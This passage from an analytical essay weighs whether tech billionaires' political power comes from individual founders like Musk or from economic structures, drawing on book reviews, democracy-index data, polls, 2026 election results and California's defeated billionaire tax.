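A reviewer in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, complains that the book tries to explain away Musk's skill, and points out that other companies bid for the same contracts, applied for the same loans and lobbied for the same tax credits. The history of the Energy Department's loan program supports this. Besides Tesla, the program lent money to Ford, Nissan and the electric-car startup Fisker, which went bankrupt in 2013, the year Tesla repaid its loan early.

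The complaint is partly unfair to Slobodian and Tarnoff. In *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian (2026) discussed how SpaceX had cut the cost of reaching orbit by more than 90 percent, and Tarnoff credited Musk's changes to production and his reusable rockets. Christianity Today's reviewer, who is not a fan, wrote in *Put Not Your Trust in Techno-Kings* (2026) of finishing Slobodian and Tarnoff's book with "a grudging respect" for Musk's achievements.

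Musk's skill explains why he and not a rival ended up with the satellites, but not what he did with them. Skill still matters to the argument about power because it affects when a powerful position comes into being. SpaceX launched its first Starlink satellites in 2019, and Amazon launched the first operational satellites of its competing network in 2025. Somebody would probably have built such a system without Musk, but Ukraine would not have had it in 2022, and nobody could have switched it off over Kherson.

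Matt McManus, reviewing the book from the left, has nearly the opposite complaint. In Jacobin's *Elon Musk Represents the Right's New Reactionary Modernism* (2026), he finds it "squarely focused on ideology" and wants more about the institutions that let Musk flourish and his relationship to the broader right. The complaint is surprising, since the jacket presents the book as being about the machine instead of the man, but it identifies a real gap. A structural explanation has to show which institutions did what, and pension funds are a good example. The review from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney notes that even Australian universities' pension funds bought into Tesla's story, and their managers were neither fans nor followers of Musk's politics.

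The Marxist reviewer Assele (2026), in *Capital's Musk*, thinks workers are missing from the explanation. He argues that companies began contracting work out as workers became more mobile and harder to discipline. Musk, in his view, is now trying to regain direct control by bringing that work back in-house. Musk and Thiel then look less like "grand strategists" than like men reacting to pressure from workers. Slobodian and Tarnoff think almost the reverse, that organized labor is now so weak that nothing restrains Musk. Tesla's factory near Berlin, the only car plant in Germany without a collective agreement, fits their view better.

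### Are the ideas a symptom?

If the founders' businesses produce their politics, then critics who attack their manifestos are not addressing the cause. Slobodian told Boston University that Musk's ideology came from his profit model, not from books, anime or video games. According to the United States Studies Centre's review, though, the book gives science fiction and gaming a larger role than that. Tarnoff applies the idea to the whole industry. He told Zhang that libertarian talk seemed plausible when companies made their money from advertising and software, but that it is fading because AI needs electricity, capital and military customers, all of which involve the state. He said Thiel no longer talks about secession as he once did.

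The timing fits an explanation based on the industry better than one based on Thiel. When he published his essay on escaping politics in 2009, Palantir was six years old, and the CIA's venture fund had been an early backer.

Farrell makes a more careful version of the argument in American Affairs' *No Exit Opportunities*. He thinks the founders' philosophy is largely a business model that "mistakenly fancies itself a political philosophy". Uber, for example, broke local taxi rules expecting them to change, and the talk of disruption justified what companies were already doing. Farrell sees "genuine idealism" in crypto and AI, and says it makes the founders' own interests harder for them to notice, since someone who sincerely believes that his company serves humanity will see a regulator as an enemy of humanity.

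John Ganz explains the founders' turn to the right by class. In *Big Tech's Class War Politics*, published in his newsletter Unpopular Front, he argues that the owners were taking back control from managers and professionals, whose unions and protests had begun to worry them. He was answering some Democratic commentators who said that progressives had driven the founders away with criticism. His account explains why the same men attack human-resources departments, journalists and civil servants. But Ganz also says that only a fraction of Silicon Valley left the Democrats. Nearly every technology owner had restless employees, so employee unrest cannot explain why Musk and Andreessen moved right and others did not.

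### Oligarchs who act on their own ideas

Evgeny Morozov thinks the individual founders are the problem. In *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley*, published in The Ideas Letter, he criticizes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas for worrying about algorithms when the oligarchs themselves "present the greater danger", with their huge fortunes, reputation as prophets, and ownership of the places where people argue. Older tycoons paid think tanks to turn their interests into policy papers, but in Morozov's account the new ones back their opinions with investments. Thiel attacked ESG, the practice of rating companies on environmental and social grounds, and backed Strive, an investment firm opposed to it. Musk and Andreessen attacked ESG too, and Morozov says Andreessen helped start another anti-ESG fund.

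This is less new than Morozov suggests. Ford used his newspaper, *The Dearborn Independent*, to publish a long series of antisemitic articles in the 1920s. Morozov's explanation of how the group formed is also structural, and close to Ganz's. He describes employees at Google, Microsoft and Amazon rebelling over military contracts and climate policy. He also cites a 2023 study of political donations by 200,000 employees in 18 industries, which found a wider gap between liberal workers and their more conservative bosses in technology than in all but two other industries.

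Morozov's best evidence is that founders promote ideas that lose them money. Elon Musk's business interests can explain why he talks about Mars, since he sells rockets, but they cannot easily explain why he keeps posting about the "great replacement", the far-right theory that elites are replacing white populations with immigrants. He also sells electric cars, mostly to people who care about the climate, and some Tesla owners have bought bumper stickers saying they bought the car before Musk went crazy. When a founder keeps pushing an idea that drives away his customers, the idea itself is part of the explanation for what he does.

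### Great men and great villains

In 1840 the Scottish writer Thomas Carlyle said that history was "at bottom the history of the Great Men", a line that MIT Technology Review recalled in a 2015 essay on Musk and Steve Jobs. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian sociologist, answered that a society has to make the great man before he can remake it. Dice's *Silicon Valley’s ‘Great Leader’ Myth Persists* (2015) quotes a passage in which the essay questions whether there would really have been "no smartphone revolution" without Jobs and Musk.

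Many founders seem to agree with Carlyle. In *‘Founder as Victim, Founder as God’*, Ibled finds that Thiel and Musk imagine the founder as the enlightened leader of a redeemed society. Farrell connects this belief to founders' reading in *Silicon Valley's thing about Great Men* (Programmable Mutter). He agrees with Greer that the Valley's favorite biographies teach founders how to be great, but he thinks the lesson has been a disaster and cites DOGE as proof. He says one of their favorite books, James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, should have been a warning, but founders tend to read it as an attack on government, when Scott was attacking the drive for efficiency that they share. Farrell is nostalgic for an older Silicon Valley of curious people who did not assume they knew the answers. DOGE took over the U.S. Digital Service, which had brought engineers like that into government.

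Some critics hold the same theory but see the founder as a villain instead of a hero. The publisher's summary of *Muskism*, on Book Marks, says that people who call Musk a messiah, a menace, a genius or a clown all treat him as an individual. Malik (2022), in *The shallowness of today's would-be messiahs*, observed that the world seemed to divide into Musk lovers and Musk haters. An essay in The Guardian argued that the "mania for founder myths" hides an ideology of inequality, citing as one example a documentary about a disgraced founder. Durán's history, in which one book inspires Thiel and Thiel inspires the rest, credits a few readers with enormous influence over events. Musk wrote in June 2025 that Trump would have lost the election without him. Critics who say that Musk bought the presidency agree with him, but their evidence cannot settle the question.

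Not all critics of the tech billionaires treat individual founders as the cause. Winters expects the famous names to change, and Kurz's argument barely depends on who the founders are. Critics can also hold a man responsible for a decision without believing that great men make history. Musk, for example, was responsible for his order over Kherson, whatever had put him in a position to give it.

### Billionaires and falling democracy scores

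In *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (2025), Wim Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, compares *Forbes* data on billionaires with democracy ratings from the Swedish research institute V-Dem, the American organization Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. *Forbes* counted 2,781 billionaires in 2024, about five times as many as at the start of the century. The share whose money came from technology rose from 3 percent in 2001 to more than 13 percent. In the ten countries with the most billionaires, the average democracy score fell over the past decade as the number of billionaires rose.

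Naudé reports a strong correlation between the rise of technology billionaires and the decline of democracy, but he presents only charts and a table, with no regression or controls for other causes. Any two things that change steadily over the same ten years will look related, as electric car sales and the decline of democracy do. He also weights the average democracy score by population, so India and China together make up about three-quarters of it and the United States about 9 percent, although the paper is mainly about the West. China was not a democracy to begin with, so technology billionaires could not have eroded democracy there.

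The table is more informative because it compares countries. The United States, India and Brazil declined, but Germany, with 132 billionaires, and Canada, with 67, remained stable. Naudé suggests that German and Canadian fortunes are older and come from industry, finance and retail, so the danger may lie in technology fortunes. His explanation is plausible, but he reached it after seeing which countries were exceptions, so it needs testing on other countries. Sweden would be a hard case, since it has more billionaires per head than the United States, several of them from technology, and one of the highest democracy ratings in the world. Hungary would be another, because Viktor Orbán weakened its democracy without any significant technology billionaires.

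The causation could also run the other way, and Naudé himself says that weaker democracy helps billionaires multiply. Inequality could also cause both the growth in billionaires and the decline of democracy. He cites research by Eli Rau and Susan Stokes on how inequality makes resentful voters elect leaders who then damage democracy. If they are right, technology billionaires and autocratic leaders could become more common together even if no billionaire tried to influence an election. A better study would compare countries with similar inequality but different numbers of technology billionaires, and check whether the billionaires or the democratic decline came first.

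### The purchase of Twitter

A founder's influence is easier to judge in a single case than across a country. One can imagine another plausible owner with the same company, laws and money, and ask whether that owner would have done much the same. The behavior of other owners in similar positions gives some idea of the answer.

The system explains Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter only in part. Other billionaires have bought into media too. Morozov lists Andreessen's investment in the newsletter platform Substack and Thiel's in the video site Rumble, and Bezos has owned *The Washington Post* since 2013. Slobodian and Tarnoff think Musk had a special reason to buy Twitter, because his fortune depends on other people's beliefs and he benefits from owning the place where they form them. But no rival offered anything like the $44 billion he agreed to pay, and Musk himself tried to back out until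 Twitter sued him. He sold more than $20 billion of Tesla stock that year, largely to pay for the purchase. Tesla lost about two-thirds of its value, so if he meant the purchase to protect his share price, it failed.

Some of what Elon Musk did after buying Twitter was ordinary. He dismissed roughly 80 percent of the staff, but *The Washington Post* had reported that the previous management planned to cut nearly a quarter, and the purchase left the company with $13 billion of debt. Any buyer with that debt would have cut deeply. He let Trump back on in November 2022, and Meta and YouTube did the same within four months.

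Musk's use of Twitter, now X, has been peculiar to him. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2023 that engineers had changed the system to promote his posts after one of Biden's did better than his. In 2024 he campaigned for Trump on the platform every day. He also told advertisers who had left, in obscene terms, that he did not want them back. An owner who wanted profit would have kept them. Zuckerberg tried hard to please Trump in 2025, but he has never used Facebook for his own political campaigning. Ganz's idea of class war can explain the layoffs at Twitter, but explaining the rest requires knowing something about Musk.

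### The growth of data-center lobbying

Lobbying for data centers, by contrast, is easier to explain by the system than by individual founders. Tarnoff's point that AI needs the state as a partner applies to anyone who builds a data center. The owner needs permits and a grid connection, and wants tax relief. Farrell, drawing on the political scientists J.S. Tan and Kathy Thelen, adds that nobody can move a data center, so an unfriendly government has leverage over its owner. This gives any owner a reason to stay on good terms with whoever is in power.

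The companies' behavior fits the systemic explanation. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to the same trade group, the Data Center Coalition, as landlords such as Digital Realty, whose executives are little known. Meta, which Zuckerberg controls, and Microsoft, which a hired manager runs, ask for much the same things. About three dozen states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax, and many did so before ChatGPT existed. Naudé's figures on lobbying in general cover a similar mix of companies. Six technology companies, including Microsoft and the Chinese company ByteDance as well as Meta and X, spent $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and employed nearly 300 lobbyists, one for every two members of Congress.

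Presidents of both parties have helped the tech industry. On January 14, 2025, the day before he warned about a "tech-industrial complex", Biden signed an order opening federal land to AI data centers. Trump replaced it in July with an order to speed up permits.

Individual founders still affect how fast and how carefully their companies get electricity for data centers. Musk's xAI ran gas turbines beside its data center in Memphis before it had an air permit for them, and a more cautious company might have waited. But if Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg all retired tomorrow, their successors would still need the electricity.

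### What each answer would fix

The test also depends on who would have owned Twitter instead of Musk. If Bezos had bought it, he might have left it alone for ten years and then begun to interfere, as he did at the *Post*, where he stopped an endorsement of Harris in 2024. If Twitter had stayed with thousands of shareholders, no single person could have turned it into a campaign tool. So X's politics depend both on Musk and on a law that lets anyone rich enough buy a platform and run it as he likes. UTS's *Elon Musk is remaking the world like Henry Ford before him* (2026) sensibly argues that one has to examine "both the man and the means at his disposal".

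Limits on individuals make sense when the outcome depends on who owns or runs a company. Congress could bar people whose companies hold large federal contracts from running government agencies, which would have kept Musk out of DOGE, or it could restrict founders' extra votes. Such rules would do nothing about lobbying over data centers, because Microsoft would continue it under any chief executive. Limits on firms are more useful in such cases. State utility commissions can make data centers pay for the power lines they need, and governments can write contracts that a supplier may not suspend on its own.

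Slobodian gave Boston University a list of options, and the choice among them depends on whether the cause is individual founders or the system. One is antitrust enforcement and democratic oversight, which makes sense if the companies are the problem. Another is to use Blue Origin instead of SpaceX and Bluesky instead of X. That helps if the problem is Musk, but Blue Origin belongs to Bezos, another tech billionaire. Tarnoff warned Zhang that Europe could free itself from Musk only to produce "a few European Musks". He prefers that governments rebuild their own abilities, and praised New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, for canceling consultants' technology contracts and moving the work in-house. Slobodian wants to spread ownership and decisions more widely, through locally run internet networks and data cooperatives.

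Naudé concludes that regulating the digital economy will fail without "decisive measures to break up the power of the broader oligarchy", but his charts cannot establish this. Krugman's similar call for smaller fortunes is better supported, since only a very rich man could have bought Twitter. But the taxes Americans usually debate would not have stopped Musk, who was worth roughly $220 billion when he bought it. A wealth tax of 3 percent a year over the previous ten years would have left his fortune about a quarter smaller, and he could still have paid the price more than three times over.

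## What has the framing done in politics?

A wealth tax and most of the other remedies that critics of the founders propose need voters' support. Since 2025, politicians have tested the oligarchy framing on voters in speeches, congressional campaigns and, in California, a direct vote on taxing billionaires.

### What the polls found

For UMass Amherst's *Views on Elon Musk and the Rise of an Oligarchy* (2025), YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults between April 4 and 9 that year, when Musk was still at DOGE. Forty-five percent agreed that the United States is an oligarchy, and 28 percent disagreed. UMass Amherst's announcement defines the word as "run by and for a few elites", and respondents who heard that definition could have answered without already knowing the word.

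*Slotkin Panned Online After Claiming That Voters Don't Know What 'Oligarchy' Means* (2025), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, cites another poll in which a majority of voters knew what the word meant. It doesn't name the pollster. If the poll just asked people whether they knew, the true share is probably lower, since people tend to overstate their vocabulary. The article also mentions a jump in Google searches for the word after Biden's farewell speech, which suggests that many listeners were interested but unsure what he meant.

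The evidence on billionaires' influence is clearer and more recent. In a poll for *Politico* in spring 2026, 61 percent said billionaires have too much influence over American politics, according to NationofChange's *Too much money, too little democracy* (2026), which does not give the sample size. Three-quarters of Harris voters thought so, and so did 55 percent of Trump voters. Thirty-nine percent believed that money can buy an election outright, which is more than the research on campaign spending supports. (The pollster, Public First, is not the political network of the same name that backed Alex Bores.)

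Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 05.12.2026* (2026) asked registered voters which groups on a list they were "most concerned about having too much influence on U.S. politics, if any", and let them pick up to four. The top three answers were billionaire CEOs, wealthy donors and large corporations, and 52 percent chose the most common one. The Democratic firm Global Strategy Group interviewed 1,000 voters for the survey in late April. The Brennan Center (2026) surveyed 2,000 registered voters at about the same time, and 89 percent blamed corruption for policies that favor billionaires and big corporations. That figure is less striking given that 95 percent also blamed corruption for officials who put staying in power first, and 83 percent for bad public services.

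People single out the technology industry much less often. When Navigator asked which industries had the most influence over Trump, oil and gas came first with 35 percent and Wall Street second with 32. One of Navigator's two summaries of the survey lists defense third, and the other lists tech and AI companies. These results fit Sanders's version of the framing, which is about the whole billionaire class, better than Durán's.

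Musk is an exception among tech billionaires because he held a government job, running DOGE. In March 2025, *Americans View Tech CEO Influence in the Trump Administration as a Negative* (Cousens 2025) reported that 74 percent thought he and other technology executives had influence in the administration, and that majorities called it a bad thing. A Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults a few weeks earlier found that 54 percent had an unfavorable view of Musk and 67 percent of Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg had just ended fact-checking and attended the inauguration, but few people in either party liked him, while Republicans mostly liked Musk.

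### The quarrel over the word

The Nation (2025) reported that Sanders opened his "Fighting Oligarchy" tour in Omaha and Iowa City, both in Midwestern swing districts, and had to move the Omaha rally to a bigger hall. Some people doubted the title at once, including the *Atlantic* writer Jemele Hill, who posted that many of the people Democrats needed to reach did not know what "oligarchy" meant. By late April the tour had drawn more than 107,000 people, some of them in conservative places such as Nampa, Idaho.

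That month Elissa Slotkin, who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan while Trump carried the state, told *Politico* that Democrats should stop saying "oligarchy" because it didn't resonate beyond coastal institutions. She suggested saying that the party opposes "kings" instead, according to Mediaite's *Dem Senator Says Party Needs to Stop Attacking ‘Oligarchy’*. A week earlier, Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, had made a similar argument on the podcast of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. He said words like "oligarchs" made Democrats "worse marketers", and Newsom seemed to agree. *Bernie Sanders torches Senate Democrat Elissa Slotkin* (Bowden, 2025) reported that Sanders replied on television that Americans "are not as dumb as Ms. Slotkin thinks they are".

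Neither side had very good evidence. Slotkin relied partly on focus groups, which are small. People who attend a Sanders rally already like Sanders, so the size of his crowds is little evidence that he was persuading anyone else. Soon afterwards, millions of people joined the "No Kings" protests of June and October 2025, which used Slotkin's preferred word, "kings". But those marches were mainly about Trump, and the slogan leaves out Zuckerberg and Bezos.

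Graham Platner, an oyster farmer and military veteran, built his Senate campaign in Maine around the word "oligarchy". He announced in August 2025 that "the enemy is the oligarchy", and Sanders endorsed him. He won the Democratic primary in June 2026 (CBS News, *Graham Platner projected to win Maine Democratic Senate primary*, 2026) but quit the race a month later over an allegation of sexual assault, which he denies. He wrote in his withdrawal letter that his voters had wanted politics that represented ordinary people, "not billionaires, oligarchs, or the political establishment" (Kinnard and Whittle, *Graham Platner withdraws from Maine Senate race*, 2026).

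### How the candidates fared

Maine Democrats replaced Platner with Troy Jackson, a logger and former president of the state senate who had lost the primary for governor in June. With about a hundred days to campaign, Jackson beat Susan Collins, a Republican who had held the seat for 30 years. *Troy Jackson Ousts Susan Collins in Maine* (Hurowitz and Campbell, 2026) describes a campaign against a system stacked in favor of the wealthy and corporations. Platner had made the same argument, whether or not Jackson used the word "oligarchy". In Michigan, Slotkin's state, Abdul El-Sayed, another Sanders ally, won the open Senate seat (Associated Press, *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race*, 2026).

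The two victories prove little by themselves, because Democrats of all kinds won that night. Winsor (2026) reports in *Democrats Have a New Center. The Old One Isn’t Taking It Well* that the columnist Matt Yglesias argued El-Sayed and Jackson had done worse than a Democrat would be expected to do in their races. But each man had a handicap. Jackson was a late substitute running against a well-known incumbent, and El-Sayed's defeated primary opponent, Representative Haley Stevens, endorsed the Republican.

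Ben Winsor, a populist, thinks the larger change was in how the whole party talked. He cites Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas after saying that the one fight in the country was over economic power. Jacobin's *Democrats Did Their Best Bernie Impression in the Midterms* (2026) similarly credits the party's wins in red states to candidates who sounded like Sanders. Jonathan Cowan of the centrist group Third Way credited the same victories to moderates.

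The best data come from *Democrats Finally Ran as Economic Populists* (Abbott and DeVeaux, 2026), which covers the campaign websites of more than 6,000 Democrats who ran for Congress between 2010 and 2026. The share of candidates who mentioned billionaires rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2026, and the share who mentioned monopolies rose from 6 to 19 percent. Newcomers accounted for most of the change. Among Democrats who won, about 93 of every 1,000 sentences on newcomers' sites attacked economic elites, compared with 36 on incumbents' sites.

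Jared Abbott and Frederick DeVeaux found no sign that more populist candidates did better than less populist ones. The finding is more credible because their research center has spent years urging Democrats to run populist campaigns. But it doesn't prove the message was useless. Candidates choose what to say partly according to where they are running, so the comparison can't show how a populist would have done with a less populist website. Attacks on billionaires by hundreds of candidates might also have improved the party's reputation everywhere, which would have helped the candidates who didn't join in. In an earlier experiment by the same center, Democrats who criticized corporate and political elites won more working-class support than those with traditional messages, but people in an experiment don't see the other side's advertisements.

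The fight over "oligarchy" ended without a clear winner. Attacks on billionaires became normal in the Democratic Party, as Sanders wanted. Slotkin's side had feared that these attacks would stop Democrats from winning in conservative states, but they did not. Nobody has shown that the attacks won votes, though, and Abbott and DeVeaux counted mentions of billionaires, not of oligarchs.

### The California billionaire tax

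In California, Proposition 40 tested whether the message could win support for a specific tax. It would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Its main sponsor, the health-care workers' union SEIU-UHW, expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly to replace federal health funding that the state was losing. Sanders held rallies for it, and Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, supported it.

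Newsom opposed the measure early and tried to keep it off the ballot. When the union offered in June to cut the rate to 2 percent, his office still called the tax fundamentally flawed. Planned Parenthood and the state's medical and teachers' associations, all usual Democratic allies, joined the opposition. They had a serious argument that a one-time levy could cost the state more than it raised if it drove away the richest residents, because California relies heavily on the income tax they pay every year. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had already begun cutting their ties with California, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Zuckerberg pledged to stay eight more years, and Meta agreed to an arrangement that would let him cover the bill and keep his ownership stake.

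Billionaires spent $378 million against California's wealth tax (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). That is about one and a half times what the crypto and AI super PACs spent on congressional races nationwide, and more than ten times what the tax's supporters spent. Brin alone gave more than $100 million. The tax on a $200 billion fortune would have been $10 billion. As in Olson's argument, a founder that rich would gain from spending $100 million if it cut the chance of passage by more than one percentage point.

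Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. They also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which billionaires had put on the ballot as a countermeasure (Yu, Hwang and Kuang 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). Proposition 42 bans future state taxes on financial assets, and only another ballot measure can undo it. The union says it will try again in 2028, but it will now have to get past that ban.

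The campaign is the clearest recent case of what Winters calls wealth defense. Men who disagree about Trump paid for it together and gained more protection than they had before. The money probably mattered, given how close the result was, but it does not explain everything. Newsom's endorsement of Proposition 42 may have helped the billionaires as much as their advertising did. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that rich interests are much better at blocking ballot measures than at passing their own, which makes the victory of Proposition 42 more impressive.

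The same voters also agreed to extend a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). In Washington State voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted a graduated income tax, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Opponents spent far less in those states, but the taxes were also of a familiar kind and fell on many thousands of people whose individual departures would matter less than Brin's. Voters can also agree with poll questions about billionaires and still vote against a tax on them. Robert Swonger, an auto glass technician who planned to vote against Proposition 40, told the Associated Press that he would like billionaires to have less money but didn't believe that "taxing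 them out of existence" would work.

### Threats against executives

Some people worry that naming a few men as enemies of democracy will encourage someone to attack them. Early on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to an outer gate and hurt nobody. About an hour later police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where they said he was threatening to burn the building down. State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and federal prosecutors added their own charges. They said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

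Altman wrote that night that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He asked people to tone down their rhetoric and wrote that much of the criticism of his industry came from sincere concern. He also called a recent article about him "incendiary", apparently meaning a long *New Yorker* investigation of his honesty, and later said he regretted the word.

If prosecutors are right about the document, the attacker's motive was fear of AI itself, and the case is poor evidence that the oligarchy framing is dangerous. The attack is a more direct problem for AI safety advocates. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, condemned the attack and said the suspect had joined its public chat server.

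The attacks on Tesla in 2025 are closer to what the worriers fear, because the attackers targeted Elon Musk for political reasons. That March, the FBI reported arson, gunfire and vandalism against the company's cars and dealerships in at least nine states. Organizers of the Tesla protests said they opposed violence, and nearly all protesters were peaceful.

Critics of the founders reply that criticizing power is not incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish a speaker for incitement only if he intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. An article about a chief executive's honesty does not meet that test, and neither does a speech about taxes. Nobody can describe unaccountable power at Meta without mentioning Zuckerberg. The founders also name people, some of them much less able to protect themselves. *The Wall Street Journal* reported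 that in November 2024 Musk reposted the name and job title of an obscure federal employee to his roughly 200 million followers, and that she took down her social media accounts after a flood of abuse.

Legal speech can still raise the risk of violence a little. In an experiment published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed Americans political advertisements that were identical except that some used mildly violent metaphors such as "fight". The metaphors increased support for political violence among people who already had aggressive personalities, but not among other people. Kalmoe measured attitudes, not acts, and the language he tested is common in politics. Sanders called his tour "Fighting Oligarchy", and Trump told his supporters to "fight" moments after a gunman shot at him in 2024.
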